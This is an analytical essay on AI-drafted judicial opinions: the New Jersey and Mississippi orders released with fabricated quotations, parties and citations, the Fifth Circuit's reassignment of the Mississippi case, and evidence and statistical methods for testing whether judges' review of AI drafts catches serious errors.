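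Every draft in Neals's chambers is supposed to go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool. The June opinion was an early draft that had gone through none of this, and Neals called its release a human error. He didn't explain who had put it on the docket or how. Using ChatGPT for legal research also doesn't obviously explain the false quotations from the defendants, since finding precedents doesn't require quoting a company's executives. The intern may have used ChatGPT for more than research, or a person may have made those mistakes.

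Neals wrote that the quick withdrawal avoided irreparable harm to the parties. That seems right, because the order only allowed the lawsuit to continue and CorMedix had lawyers who read it closely. But the opinion was public for 23 days, and anyone could have cited it in another case. Neals said he removed it from public view partly because he worried that litigants, including people without lawyers, might rely on it.

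The ban on AI didn't protect the court. A rule requiring judges to review AI-assisted drafts wouldn't have protected it either, because nobody would have known this draft was AI-assisted. A court that wants to review such drafts has to either review every draft or find out how its staff produced each one. A complete ban would also be hard to define, because some ordinary research tools now have AI built in. Neals exempts those tools, but his citation checker is partly AI, so he tells his clerks to verify its results.

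### The Mississippi restraining order

The Mississippi case had greater consequences. In 2025, the state passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, training and course content in public schools and colleges. Teachers, professors, students, parents and several organizations sued in June. On July 20, federal trial judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law while the court considered a longer-lasting order.

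Much of what the order said about the case was false. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the problems that the appeals court later identified:

- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University.
- It named two defendants whom nobody had sued, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education.
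- It stated that three universities had already canceled DEI programs because of the law, although the record contained no evidence of this.
- It quoted four phrases from the law, including "critical race theory", that don't appear in it.
- It cited declarations, which are signed written statements used as evidence, from four people who don't appear in the record and may not exist.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. On July 23, the court took the order off the public docket and posted a corrected one, dated July 20. The state asked the court to restore the original alongside the corrected one, but the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical".

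The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* as a decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighboring states, but no such case exists. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation that same month, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026).

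This second failure is harder to excuse than the first. The July 20 draft was released without review, but by July 23 the court knew that the order contained false statements and had gone back to fix it. Looking up every citation would have shown that *Cousins* didn't exist. Perhaps the staff corrected only the errors the state had complained about, which is natural but assumes that the state had found them all.

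Wingate (2025) also gave his account in a letter to the Administrative Office in October. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information on the docket. Someone then posted an early draft instead of the final one, and Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". He explained that he had used "clerical" to mean that staff had failed to confirm certain information, and that the legal reasoning and the result were not at fault.

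If the clerk used Perplexity only to summarize the docket, the summary was poor, because the docket would have shown who the parties were. That explanation also doesn't account for *Cousins*, which isn't docket information. Wingate didn't mention the case in his letter, even though Mississippi Today had questioned it about three months earlier.

Wingate and Neals sent their letters a day apart and described the failure in almost the same words. Each wrote that the order was an early draft that "had not gone through the standard review process". Both accounts may be accurate, but the shared wording makes them less useful as independent explanations of how a draft gets released by mistake.

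### The Fifth Circuit's decision

Wingate later replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court makes a final ruling. The plaintiffs had argued that House Bill 1193 was dangerously vague and violated free speech, according to News From The States. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, arguing that the law restricts institutions and educators but not students.

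The appeal concerned the injunction, but the faulty restraining order came up at oral argument. One judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That is hard to establish afterward, because removing a fake case from an opinion doesn't show how the judge would have ruled without it.

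On October 22, 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit canceled the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to give the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion cited "extraordinarily grave errors" and called the trial court proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The Fifth Circuit rarely takes a case away from a trial judge, but the panel found that this case met both of the court's tests for doing so. The panel imposed no sanctions.

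The panel also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. But Wingate had admitted using AI only for the July draft. The remark doesn't establish that AI was responsible for the legal reasoning, and human judges misread precedents too. The decision is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems handle constitutional law, though it is good evidence about the false parties, quotations and citation.

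Smith's opinion didn't decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, but he used ten pages of it to tell the next judge how to read the law and which precedents to apply. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined the opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. She added that the next judge should make sure the law doesn't stop teachers from teaching students not to discriminate, in line with federal employment law.

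Mississippi can now enforce the law while the case continues. The plaintiffs lost their injunction partly because of the court's mistakes. They might have lost it anyway, given the panel's view of the law, but they now have to start again before a new judge more than a year after filing suit.

The panel could read the original restraining order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Smith wrote that the judges were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have it. Wingate says he removed the order so that nobody would cite it, and that the clerk's office is keeping a copy. He also considers the docket transparent because it recorded the replacement, but in the panel's view the court replaced the order without explanation. A court can mark a faulty order as withdrawn and leave it online, which warns people not to rely on it and lets others work out what went wrong.

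### How the mistakes came to light

Courts outside the United States have had similar problems. In 2023, Brazil's National Council of Justice began investigating a federal judge in the state of Acre whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge blamed a mistake by an overworked staff member. In 2026, a Quebec judgment that cited invented cases came to public attention.

In both American cases, the losing side's lawyers found the first errors. CorMedix had a partner at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, a large corporate law firm, and Mississippi had its attorney general's office. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice that a quotation was false. Even Mississippi's lawyers may have missed the *Cousins* citation, which stayed in the order until the appeals court examined it about 15 months later.

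Neither these cases nor the public database of AI hallucinations shows how often AI-assisted drafts contain serious errors. The known failures are also the easiest to spot, since a made-up plaintiff is much more noticeable than an omitted argument. Volokh's test requires a comparison with opinions written entirely by people, which nobody has checked as closely.

These cases are also weak evidence about the AI systems available at the end of 2026. The staff used consumer tools from mid-2025, and neither judge identified the model version or the instructions his staff gave it. A product designed for courts might check each citation against a legal database before showing anyone the draft. A court could test whether such a product would have avoided these errors by giving it the same filings and checking what it writes.

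### Which check would catch which mistake

The errors in the two cases call for different kinds of checking. A citation checker compares an opinion's citations, and ideally its quotations, with a database of real law. A record check compares the opinion with the complaint, exhibits and other documents in the case. To catch the remaining errors, a lawyer has to read the precedents and decide whether the opinion describes them correctly.

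| Mistake | Case | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A Fourth Circuit decision that doesn't exist | Mississippi | Citation checker |
| Quotations that aren't in the cited decisions | New Jersey | Citation checker, if it compares quotations |
| Phrases that aren't in House Bill 1193 | Mississippi | Citation checker, if it covers new statutes |
| Statements the defendants say they never made | New Jersey | Record |
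| Eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who weren't in the case | Mississippi | Record |
| Unsupported claim about three universities, and declarations from four unknown people | Mississippi | Record |
| Wrong outcomes for cited cases | New Jersey | Lawyer's reading |
| Misread Supreme Court precedents | Mississippi | Lawyer's reading |

A citation checker that only confirms that cases exist would have caught just the first of these. The New Jersey opinion attributed its false quotations to real decisions, so each citation would have passed. A court that relied on such a tool could issue an opinion full of invented quotations even though the vendor had truthfully reported that it had verified every case.

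Checking the record would have caught the largest group of errors, and much of that work needs no legal training. Someone with the Mississippi complaint could have checked the order's list of parties against it in a few minutes. Confirming that nothing in the record supports the claim about the universities would take longer, because it requires reading through all the evidence. Software can do some of this work, but only if the court gives it the case file as well as a database of precedents.

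Software could catch some of the misstated case outcomes, but others need a lawyer's review. Suppose an opinion refuses to dismiss a lawsuit and says the court in an earlier case did the same. If the earlier court actually dismissed the suit, the case may support the other side. A database that records outcomes could flag a simple error like this, but many rulings dismiss some claims and keep others, so a lawyer has to find the relevant part.

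Only a lawyer's reading would reliably catch the misread precedents. These mistakes are also the closest to Volokh's worry about new rules, since a draft that misstates a precedent may build a new rule on the error. In Mississippi, the panel's complaint about precedent concerned the central issue in the case, whereas a mechanical check could have removed *Cousins* in seconds. Courts that respond to these scandals only by buying better citation checkers will fix the most embarrassing errors but leave misread precedents uncorrected.

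Wingate has added two safeguards. A second law clerk must independently review every draft before it goes to him, and staff must print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule is good because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. But it won't catch a made-up plaintiff, and it will catch a misread precedent only if someone compares the printouts with the draft. Researchers have studied in experiments whether a second reader would notice such mistakes.

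More review also wouldn't have prevented the original releases, because those drafts never went through the existing review. Neither judge described a change to the filing step. A court could set up its docketing system to reject any opinion unless a named reviewer has approved that exact version, so any edit would require a new approval. Wingate's corrected order would then have needed its own approval, and the reviewer would have had to check the whole order again, including *Cousins*.

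## Does human review catch the errors that matter?

A second reader, such as the extra law clerk Wingate now requires, improves a draft only by noticing a mistake and getting it fixed. Reviewers can also make a draft worse, for instance by cutting a correct sentence they misunderstood.

Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain a serious error before review, *c* the share of those drafts that reviewers fix, and *f* the share of sound drafts into which reviewers introduce a serious error. After review, the share of opinions with a serious error is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. In an invented example, 5% of an AI's drafts have a serious error, reviewers fix 60% of those, and they introduce a serious error into 1% of the sound ones. Review then cuts the error rate from 5% to about 3%. If a better AI makes serious errors in only 1% of its drafts and the reviewers perform the same, review raises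 the rate from 1% to about 1.4%. Because the result depends on *c* and *f* as well as *e*, a court that has tested only its AI doesn't yet know whether review will help.

### How appeals judges check staff attorneys' drafts

Federal appeals judges have been checking other people's drafts for decades. About 87% of their courts' opinions are unpublished, and staff attorneys write many of these. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) describes this process. In some circuits, a staff attorney first considers whether the case needs oral argument. If it doesn't, the attorney may write a proposed decision and an explanatory memo for three judges to review. In the Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighboring states, whenever someone without a lawyer brings a civil appeal, staff attorneys prepare a memo and a draft order before the judges have seen the case.

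In the District of Columbia Circuit, a panel can dispose of dozens of these cases at a single conference. Alex Kozinski, a former Ninth Circuit judge, wrote that there was "simply no time or opportunity for the judges to fine-tune" the language of such drafts. Richard Posner, a former Seventh Circuit judge, criticized courts where the staff attorney's memo goes to each of the three judges in turn and they vote without meeting or telephoning. He thought the temptation to sign "with little real consideration of the case must be great".

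Figures on how long judges spend on each appeal are hard to find. *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (McAlister, 2023) repeats two other scholars' estimate that judges give some appeals only "a few minutes", which is an informed description rather than a measurement. A panel that decided 36 cases in a three-hour session would spend five minutes on each, but its judges might have read the staff attorneys' drafts carefully beforehand. Practice also varies. In the Seventh Circuit, one judge on the panel edits the draft, and the Second Circuit told Brown and colleagues that its panels rely on the drafts "in varying degrees".

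Outsiders can't tell from an opinion how closely anyone read it. In *Downright Indifference*, McAlister (2020) looked at 104 decisions that the Fourth Circuit issued in one week of October 2016. Sixty-nine were in appeals by people without lawyers, and only 21 of those showed any independent reasoning by the appeals court. The rest adopted the trial court's reasons or simply found no error. Brown and colleagues found a dissent in about 1% of a sample of 931 unpublished opinions from across the circuits. The judges may have agreed because the cases were easy, or because nobody looked closely enough to find a reason to disagree. An AI staff attorney could write a thousand well-organized words in each of these cases, which would make it even harder for outsiders to tell whether a judge had thought about the case.

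Workload seems to affect how closely judges review decisions. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus 2020) cites research by Bert Huang, which found that when immigration appeals flooded the Second and Ninth Circuits, those courts began reversing fewer ordinary civil judgments. There is no obvious reason the civil cases would have become easier at the same time, so the busier judges were probably deferring more to the lower courts. They were reviewing the decisions of trial courts, not the work of staff attorneys, but a shortage of attention would affect both kinds of review. If a court uses AI to produce drafts faster and has each judge approve more of them, it should expect weaker review.

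The law professor Marin Levy defends the screening system. According to McAlister, Levy argues that courts are right to spend less time on repetitive or frivolous appeals, and on claims that have already had a meaningful review, so judges can concentrate on cases that are difficult or may make new law. The argument is strong if courts sort cases accurately. But they often sort by type of litigant, and Copus estimated that about 10% of civil appeals by people without lawyers were as likely to involve an error as other civil appeals. A quick look at the staff attorney's draft may not be enough in those cases.

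### The Veterans' Appeals experiment

The Board of Veterans' Appeals in effect ran a large experiment on reviewing decisions before release. The board is part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and hears appeals from veterans whose claims, mostly for disability compensation, the department has denied. Its roughly 90 judges used to decide about 50,000 cases a year, or more than 500 each. In 1998, it set up a quality review program to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court above it overturned.

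For nearly 15 years, the board had a team of full-time staff attorneys review a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions before release. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could then correct the opinion.

*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Cases were chosen for review at random, so the reviewed cases should have differed from the others only in being reviewed. Veterans appealed the reviewed decisions about as often as the others, and the higher court reversed them about as often. Both rates should have been lower if the program worked, and with so many cases, the estimates were precise. One of the four researchers, David Ames, had run the review office.

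The reviewers were careful and qualified. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow, calls them an elite group. The problem was that the board also used their findings to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, which was between 91% and 95%. Every error the team recorded lowered that rate, and the board counted errors very leniently. If the rate came directly from the team's findings, the reviewers recorded errors in only 5% to 9% of the drafts they read. Even if the judges fixed all of those errors, review would have changed too few decisions to reduce reversals by much.

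When the team passed a draft as free of errors and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. So the reviewers were passing many drafts that the court found inadequate. The error rate among all approved decisions may be lower, because veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about the program than about what careful lawyers can notice. A reviewer might see that a judge had barely explained why a medical report didn't count, and say nothing because the board's standard didn't treat that as an error. The team also could only advise the judge, not change or reject a draft. Both problems could easily arise with AI drafts, especially in a court that has told the public its AI is 95% accurate and would be embarrassed by a lower number.

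*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the board used the program largely to reassure Congress. They still think quality review can work, and base their proposals on a pilot that Ames designed while at the board. More recently, GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that the board was still checking random drafts each month but hadn't fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors.

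### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output when other evidence should have changed the person's mind. It can lead a judge to accept something false in an AI's draft, such as a precedent that doesn't exist, or to overlook something the draft left out. If the draft discusses three precedents and omits a fourth that controls the case, a judge who relies on it as a guide to the law may never think to look for the fourth.

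Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a judge would have sentenced a defendant to 24 months, but first reads a draft that proposes 40, thinks that is too harsh and settles on 34. The judge read the draft, disagreed with it and changed it, so any record of the review will suggest that it worked, but the draft still added ten months to the sentence. In an opinion, the anchor may be the way the issue is framed. A judge will approach a case differently if the draft opens with the question of whether a litigant was diligent enough to deserve an excuse than if it opens with the question of whether the post office caused the delay.

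A law clerk's memo can also anchor a judge, but AI drafts add the risk of automation bias. That risk depends on how much the judge trusts the AI. A judge who distrusts AI may make the opposite mistake and reject sound drafts, which would increase *f* in the formula above.

There is good evidence that judges are prone to anchoring. *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and the framing of a problem influenced their decisions in ways that could produce errors. In a later study, irrelevant numbers skewed the damages and sentences that judges chose. Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, adds that judges can partly correct for a bias when they know about it and want to, but that general awareness of bias doesn't seem to be enough. A training session on automation bias is therefore unlikely to solve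 the problem by itself.

Experiments with AI recommendations are less conclusive. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which cases came to the judge with a computer-generated risk assessment and a recommendation about cash bail. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the bail decisions, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). The software was a simple scoring system and didn't write persuasive paragraphs as a language model can, so the result is weak evidence of how judges would treat a full draft.

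In another 2025 experiment, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks. The students did some with OpenAI's o1-preview model, some with a legal research product and some without AI. Their work with o1-preview had deeper analysis but also contained some hallucinations that they failed to catch before handing it in. With the research product, they produced about as few hallucinations as without AI, which suggests that better tools can make up for some weak checking. These results may not apply to judges using current tools, because the participants were students doing short exercises and the AI models are now old.

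Neither experiment measured how many of the serious errors in an AI's draft opinions a judge would find in the time available, which is what a court most needs to know. A national trial in Pakistan came closer to ordinary judicial work but didn't measure this either.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. (It is unrelated to the paper of the same name about Brazil.) For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

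The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of Pakistan's total, to three groups. The largest group got JudgeGPT and six 90-minute classes on using it, which covered legal research, drafting and how to check for invented citations. Another group got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group got only the general course. Pakistan's Supreme Court had cautioned judges to verify JudgeGPT's references and keep humans in charge of decisions.

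| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training on how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |

The training led judges to use the tool far more. It also led them to ask for more help with improving and summarizing text and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, where hallucinations are more likely and answers are harder to check.

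Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges they had assigned to JudgeGPT and its training in March 2024. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases that year than it would have without the program, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases didn't rise and may have fallen very slightly. The researchers estimate the courts saved about $38 for every dollar they spent on the tool.

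Writing quality did not decline either. The researchers collected about 4,000 judgments the judges wrote before and after the trial began. An AI grader compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge for clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later judgment better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the training, and 42% of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers graded a sample without knowing which judgments were which. Their combined assessment matched the AI grader's 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the two lawyers agreed with each other (73%).

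These results are encouraging for using AI in courts, but the trial wasn't designed to show whether judges catch the AI's mistakes. Nobody planted errors in JudgeGPT's answers or counted how many false statements reached the final judgments. A grader who prefers the clearer of two judgments may not know whether its account of the evidence matches the case file. The data also covers only appeals to other judges within the district courts, and the researchers expect it may take several years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

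The trial compared judges who had AI with judges who didn't, and in both groups a judge was responsible for every decision. It had no group in which drafts took effect unreviewed, so it can't show how much of the good result was due to the judges' checking. The drafts might have been fine without it, or the judges might have removed many errors.

The chat logs give some reason for concern. In nearly 60% of their prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT for information, and in another fifth they asked it to carry out something they had already decided. In the remaining fifth, they asked it to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input from them. This last group is close to Judicial Staff Attorney 2.0, in which the AI proposes the result. Anchoring is most dangerous there because the judge may not have an independent view to compare with the AI's.

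The judges had little time for checking. Before the JudgeGPT trial, the average participant decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes per case. Judges with JudgeGPT didn't report spending significantly more time on research. If they were resolving more cases in the same hours, they were spending less time on each. That may be a gain in efficiency, since polishing sentences takes time and adds little, but the trial can't rule out that judges saved some of that time by checking less.

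### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can be harmful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms and assume they will notice and correct errors. Green reviewed the evidence and concluded that people mostly can't do this reliably.

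If he is right, the requirement does harm as well as wasting time. An agency can adopt a flawed system that it couldn't otherwise defend, because it can point to the person who checks each result. The agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong, and the public believes it has a protection that doesn't exist.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals illustrates the argument, even though people wrote its drafts. The board had a review team and a reassuring accuracy rate, but its decisions did not measurably improve. A court could do the same with AI by buying a drafting tool that misreads precedent, announcing that a judge approves every opinion, and giving each judge 40 drafts a day to approve.

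Green's argument is also a problem for Volokh's condition, which assumes that judges reviewing single drafts can spot a badly fitting rule. Even evaluators with both sides' briefs and plenty of time may struggle to notice that a draft has added a requirement to an old holding, and a busy judge with only the draft and a few minutes will probably do worse. Review would then be weakest where Volokh wants to rely on it. A court that finds this weakness might do better to fix it, or to keep the AI away from such cases, than to rely on a judge's review.

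A reviewer who catches 30% of serious errors and introduces none still prevents some wrongful evictions, so a low catch rate alone doesn't justify releasing drafts unreviewed. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. For a court, this means measuring what share of errors its judges catch before anyone treats their review as a safeguard.

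### Ways to make review work better

The simplest protection against anchoring is for the judge to read the briefs and write down a tentative result, with a sentence or two of reasons, before opening the AI's draft. Suppose the judge in a late-appeal case writes "excuse the delay, same as the mail precedent". The draft comes out the other way because this litigant, unlike the one in the precedent, didn't phone the clerk. The judge has a specific disagreement to investigate, and will probably find that the earlier court never relied on the phone call. A judge who had read the draft first might have accepted the distinction without questioning it.

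Dominguez Braswell proposes AI software that prompts the judge to frame the issue before it offers any help, then shows that framing next to the parties' versions. It would also record the judge's first inclination and show it again later for comparison. Nobody has tested the idea, and Dominguez Braswell warns that a badly designed version could reinforce the judge's first instinct instead of testing it. The record of a judge's private thinking would also need strong protection.

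Deciding a case before reading the AI's draft takes a lot of time, because the judge has to read the briefs, which is a large part of the work the draft was supposed to save. The court would still save the writing time. If it doesn't have time for judges to read the briefs in a category of cases, it should at least acknowledge that they are mostly approving the AI's decisions there.

Opposing drafts, one for each possible result, are an easier way to reveal what a single draft hides. The main advantage is that each opinion must address the facts and precedents that hurt the other side. The opinion granting an excuse would emphasize that the mail precedent depended only on the delay, which the opinion refusing one had obscured. The judge would also have no single recommendation to defer to. However, if one model writes both opinions, both may contain the same misreading or invented fact. Using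 a different developer's model for the second opinion would reduce this risk, but the parties' briefs remain the best check.

Judges shouldn't spend their time on errors that software or an assistant can find. Before a draft reaches the judge, one or the other should confirm that its citations exist, its quotations are accurate and its list of parties matches the docket. JudgeGPT's linked footnotes make some of these checks quicker, but only if the judge opens them. With the checks done, the judge can concentrate on whether the precedents support the draft and whether anything important is missing. The court should tell judges exactly what the checks cover, because a green tick next to every citation could easily lead them to trust the rest of the draft too much.

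Software could also help identify drafts that need closer review. Copus proposes using a court's past rulings to estimate how often it reverses in cases like the one at hand. If the court usually reverses and the draft affirms, the judge has a reason to read the record closely. Copus developed the idea partly to catch decisions by staff attorneys and panels that are out of line with the court as a whole, and it would work just as well for AI drafts. But because the method checks only results, it would miss a draft that reaches the usual result through a new and badly fitting rule.

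Even after making these changes, the court still has to find out whether review is working, which it can do by planting errors. Airport security agencies similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners examine. A court could take AI drafts that experienced lawyers have verified, add one serious error to some of them, and mix them all into the judges' ordinary work. The share of planted errors that the judges fix estimates *c*. The verified drafts without planted errors give an estimate of *f*, since any serious error in the judge's final version must have come from the review.

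The planted errors should resemble the ones an AI staff attorney makes, and should vary in difficulty. They might include an invented case, a quotation with a missing "not", a statement that no witness made, an omitted controlling precedent and a condition added to an old holding. If judges catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The court would need more errors of each kind to learn which kinds its judges miss.

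The filing system must block the release of any planted version, which it can do by accepting only drafts that the court has marked as genuine. Judges should know that the program exists, but not which drafts are tests. Knowing this will probably make them read more carefully, which is a benefit as long as the program continues.

Someone other than the court's own managers should count the errors, because the veterans' board shows what can happen when an agency evaluates its own work. Judges also need to be free to disagree with the AI without the career pressure that comes with China's FaXin system. A court could treat a caught error as a success for the judge and a useful report for the developer. If its judges caught nearly all the invented cases but only a fifth of the added conditions, the court would know that they should spend any extra hour comparing the draft's rules with the old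 opinions rather than reading citations.

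## How much testing would justify dropping review, and when would the result lapse?

If an AI makes very few serious errors, or judges rarely catch them, a court will wonder why it still pays judges to read the drafts. Volokh argues that courts could eventually stop requiring this review, drawing on how professions stop supervising people.

### From checking the work to judging the worker

Volokh models the AI Promotion on promotions such as an associate's to partner and a medical resident's to attending physician. He calls such a promotion a switch from "retail" evaluation, in which a partner checks whether each brief is right, to "wholesale" evaluation, in which the partners decide whether the associate's work in general meets the firm's standard, which is lower than perfection.

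He thinks evaluators can't sensibly call an AI bad at judging if its judgments keep persuading them. An AI's promotion could also rest on better evidence than a person's, because a court can test an AI as often as it likes. Those who choose judges and law firm partners mostly go by credentials, reputation and informal impressions, partly because formal tests late in a career would demoralize many people.

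Volokh admits in a footnote that the analogy is too simple, since some senior associates get little supervision and some junior partners still have their work reviewed. It also has other weaknesses. A new partner is the same person the firm evaluated, but a vendor can put a different model behind the same product name overnight. A partner also handles a limited number of matters, while an AI that gets a rule wrong may repeat the mistake in every case that involves it. The court therefore needs to know how much evidence would justify dropping review and how long that evidence stays valid. Volokh doesn't calculate how much evidence is needed, but the calculation is short.

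### What a clean sample proves

Suppose checkers examine 300 of an AI's drafts, picked at random, and find no serious error. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that *n* random drafts all have no serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 drafts and a true rate of 1%, that chance is only about 5%, so the court can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%.

To find this limit for any clean sample, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. Unless the sample is small, the answer is close to 3/*n*. For a court that issues 5,000 opinions a year, the limits are:

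| Clean drafts in the test | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 5,000 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

These figures assume that the checkers find every serious error. If they find only 60%, the true rate could still be about 1.7%, or 83 opinions a year, even when they find no serious errors in 300 drafts. The checkers need more time and better materials than a judge doing ordinary review, or they will miss the same kinds of errors that the judge would.

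A zero-error test also often rejects good systems. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would produce 300 clean drafts only about 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors is less likely to reject such an AI. One serious error in about 475 drafts supports the same 1% limit, and so do two in about 630. The court has to fix the sample size and the number of errors allowed before the test starts. Otherwise, it could keep adding drafts until the AI happened to pass.

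An average of 1% can also hide a category of cases that the AI always gets wrong. Suppose 25 of the 5,000 cases each year involve an unusual kind of lease, and the AI misreads the governing statute every time. There is again about a 22% chance that none of those cases will be among the 300. With a single AI, every tenant who signed that kind of lease could lose, whereas human errors are more likely to be scattered because different attorneys misunderstand different things.

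### Why new rules need their own test

If 2% of drafts propose new legal rules, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. If none of the six has a serious error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for new-rule drafts is still about 39%, from solving (1 − *p*)^6 = 0.05. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 50%, but it is too rough for a sample this small.) The court issues about 100 new-rule opinions a year, so an AI that passed the overall test could still make serious errors in as many as 39 of them. An AI that made a serious error in one new-rule draft in five would have about a 26% chance of producing six drafts without one.

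This is a serious gap in a test meant to satisfy Volokh's condition. To bring the limit for new rules down to 1%, the court would need about 300 clean new-rule drafts. To find that many, it would have to sample 15,000 ordinary drafts, or three years of its output.

The practical alternative, as in the test for fit, is to seek out closed cases that required a new rule. A single court may not have 300 such cases, but the courts of one state could pool theirs, since they apply the same law. They should prefer cases decided after the model was trained, because the model might otherwise reproduce rules from its training data. The result would apply only to new-rule drafts, so the court would report it separately from the result for routine drafts.

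An AI could then be fit to write routine opinions without review, while people still checked drafts that set new legal rules. This partial review would work only if the court could tell the two kinds of draft apart.

### Comparing the AI with people by a margin

The clean-sample test sets a fixed ceiling on the error rate, but Volokh's standard is relative. If 4% of a court's current opinions contain serious errors, an AI with a 2% rate would be an improvement, even though it would fail a test with a 1% ceiling. The test should compare the AI's opinions with the judge-edited opinions the court releases now.

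A small comparison that finds no statistically significant difference isn't enough to justify dropping review. Suppose evaluators check 100 AI drafts and 100 current opinions in the same cases and find four serious errors in each group. The AI's true error rate could still plausibly be 4.6 percentage points higher than the court's, which would mean more than twice as many errors.

Courts could deal with this problem by using a non-inferiority test, as drug researchers do. Before the test, the court chooses a margin, which is the largest shortfall it would accept. The AI passes only if the evidence rules out a larger shortfall. This puts the burden of proof on the AI, so the AI will usually fail a test that is too small.

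Let *a* be the share of AI drafts with a serious error, *h* the share of current opinions with one, and *n* the number of drafts in each group. With 95% confidence, the AI's true rate exceeds the court's by no more than about:

*a* − *h* + 1.645 × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*]

Suppose that in 1,000 cases, evaluators find serious errors in 38 AI drafts and 40 current opinions. The formula gives a limit of 1.2 percentage points. The AI would pass with a margin of two points but fail with a margin of one, even though it made slightly fewer errors.

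The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, but the AI and the court's staff wrote about the same cases, and some cases are hard for everyone. Using the same cases makes the test more precise as well as fairer. If both erred in the same 15 cases, the AI erred alone in 23 and the staff alone in 25. A calculation based on those 48 cases lowers the limit to about 0.9 points, which is just low enough to pass with the one-point margin.

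Choosing the margin is a policy decision. Volokh notes that some clients might accept briefs slightly worse than an average lawyer's if the software were much cheaper. Those clients would both save the money and bear the risk, whereas a court would keep the savings while litigants suffered from any additional errors. That is a good reason to set a very small margin or, where someone could lose a home or go to jail, to require the AI to do better than current opinions. But delay harms litigants too. Someone who has waited a year for a ruling on a routine motion might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of error to get one this week.

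### Weighting errors by seriousness

Errors that meet the definition of serious can still differ greatly in their effects. To weight them, as Volokh suggests, a court could assign points to each kind before the test. Suppose it gives 1 point to an invented citation that didn't affect the result, and 10 points to a wrong result or a misstatement of binding law in a published opinion. The 38 and 40 errors from the same example might then break down like this:

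| | Points each | AI drafts | Current opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation, same result | 1 | 30 | 38 |
| Wrong result, or published misstatement of law | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Number of errors | | 38 | 40 |
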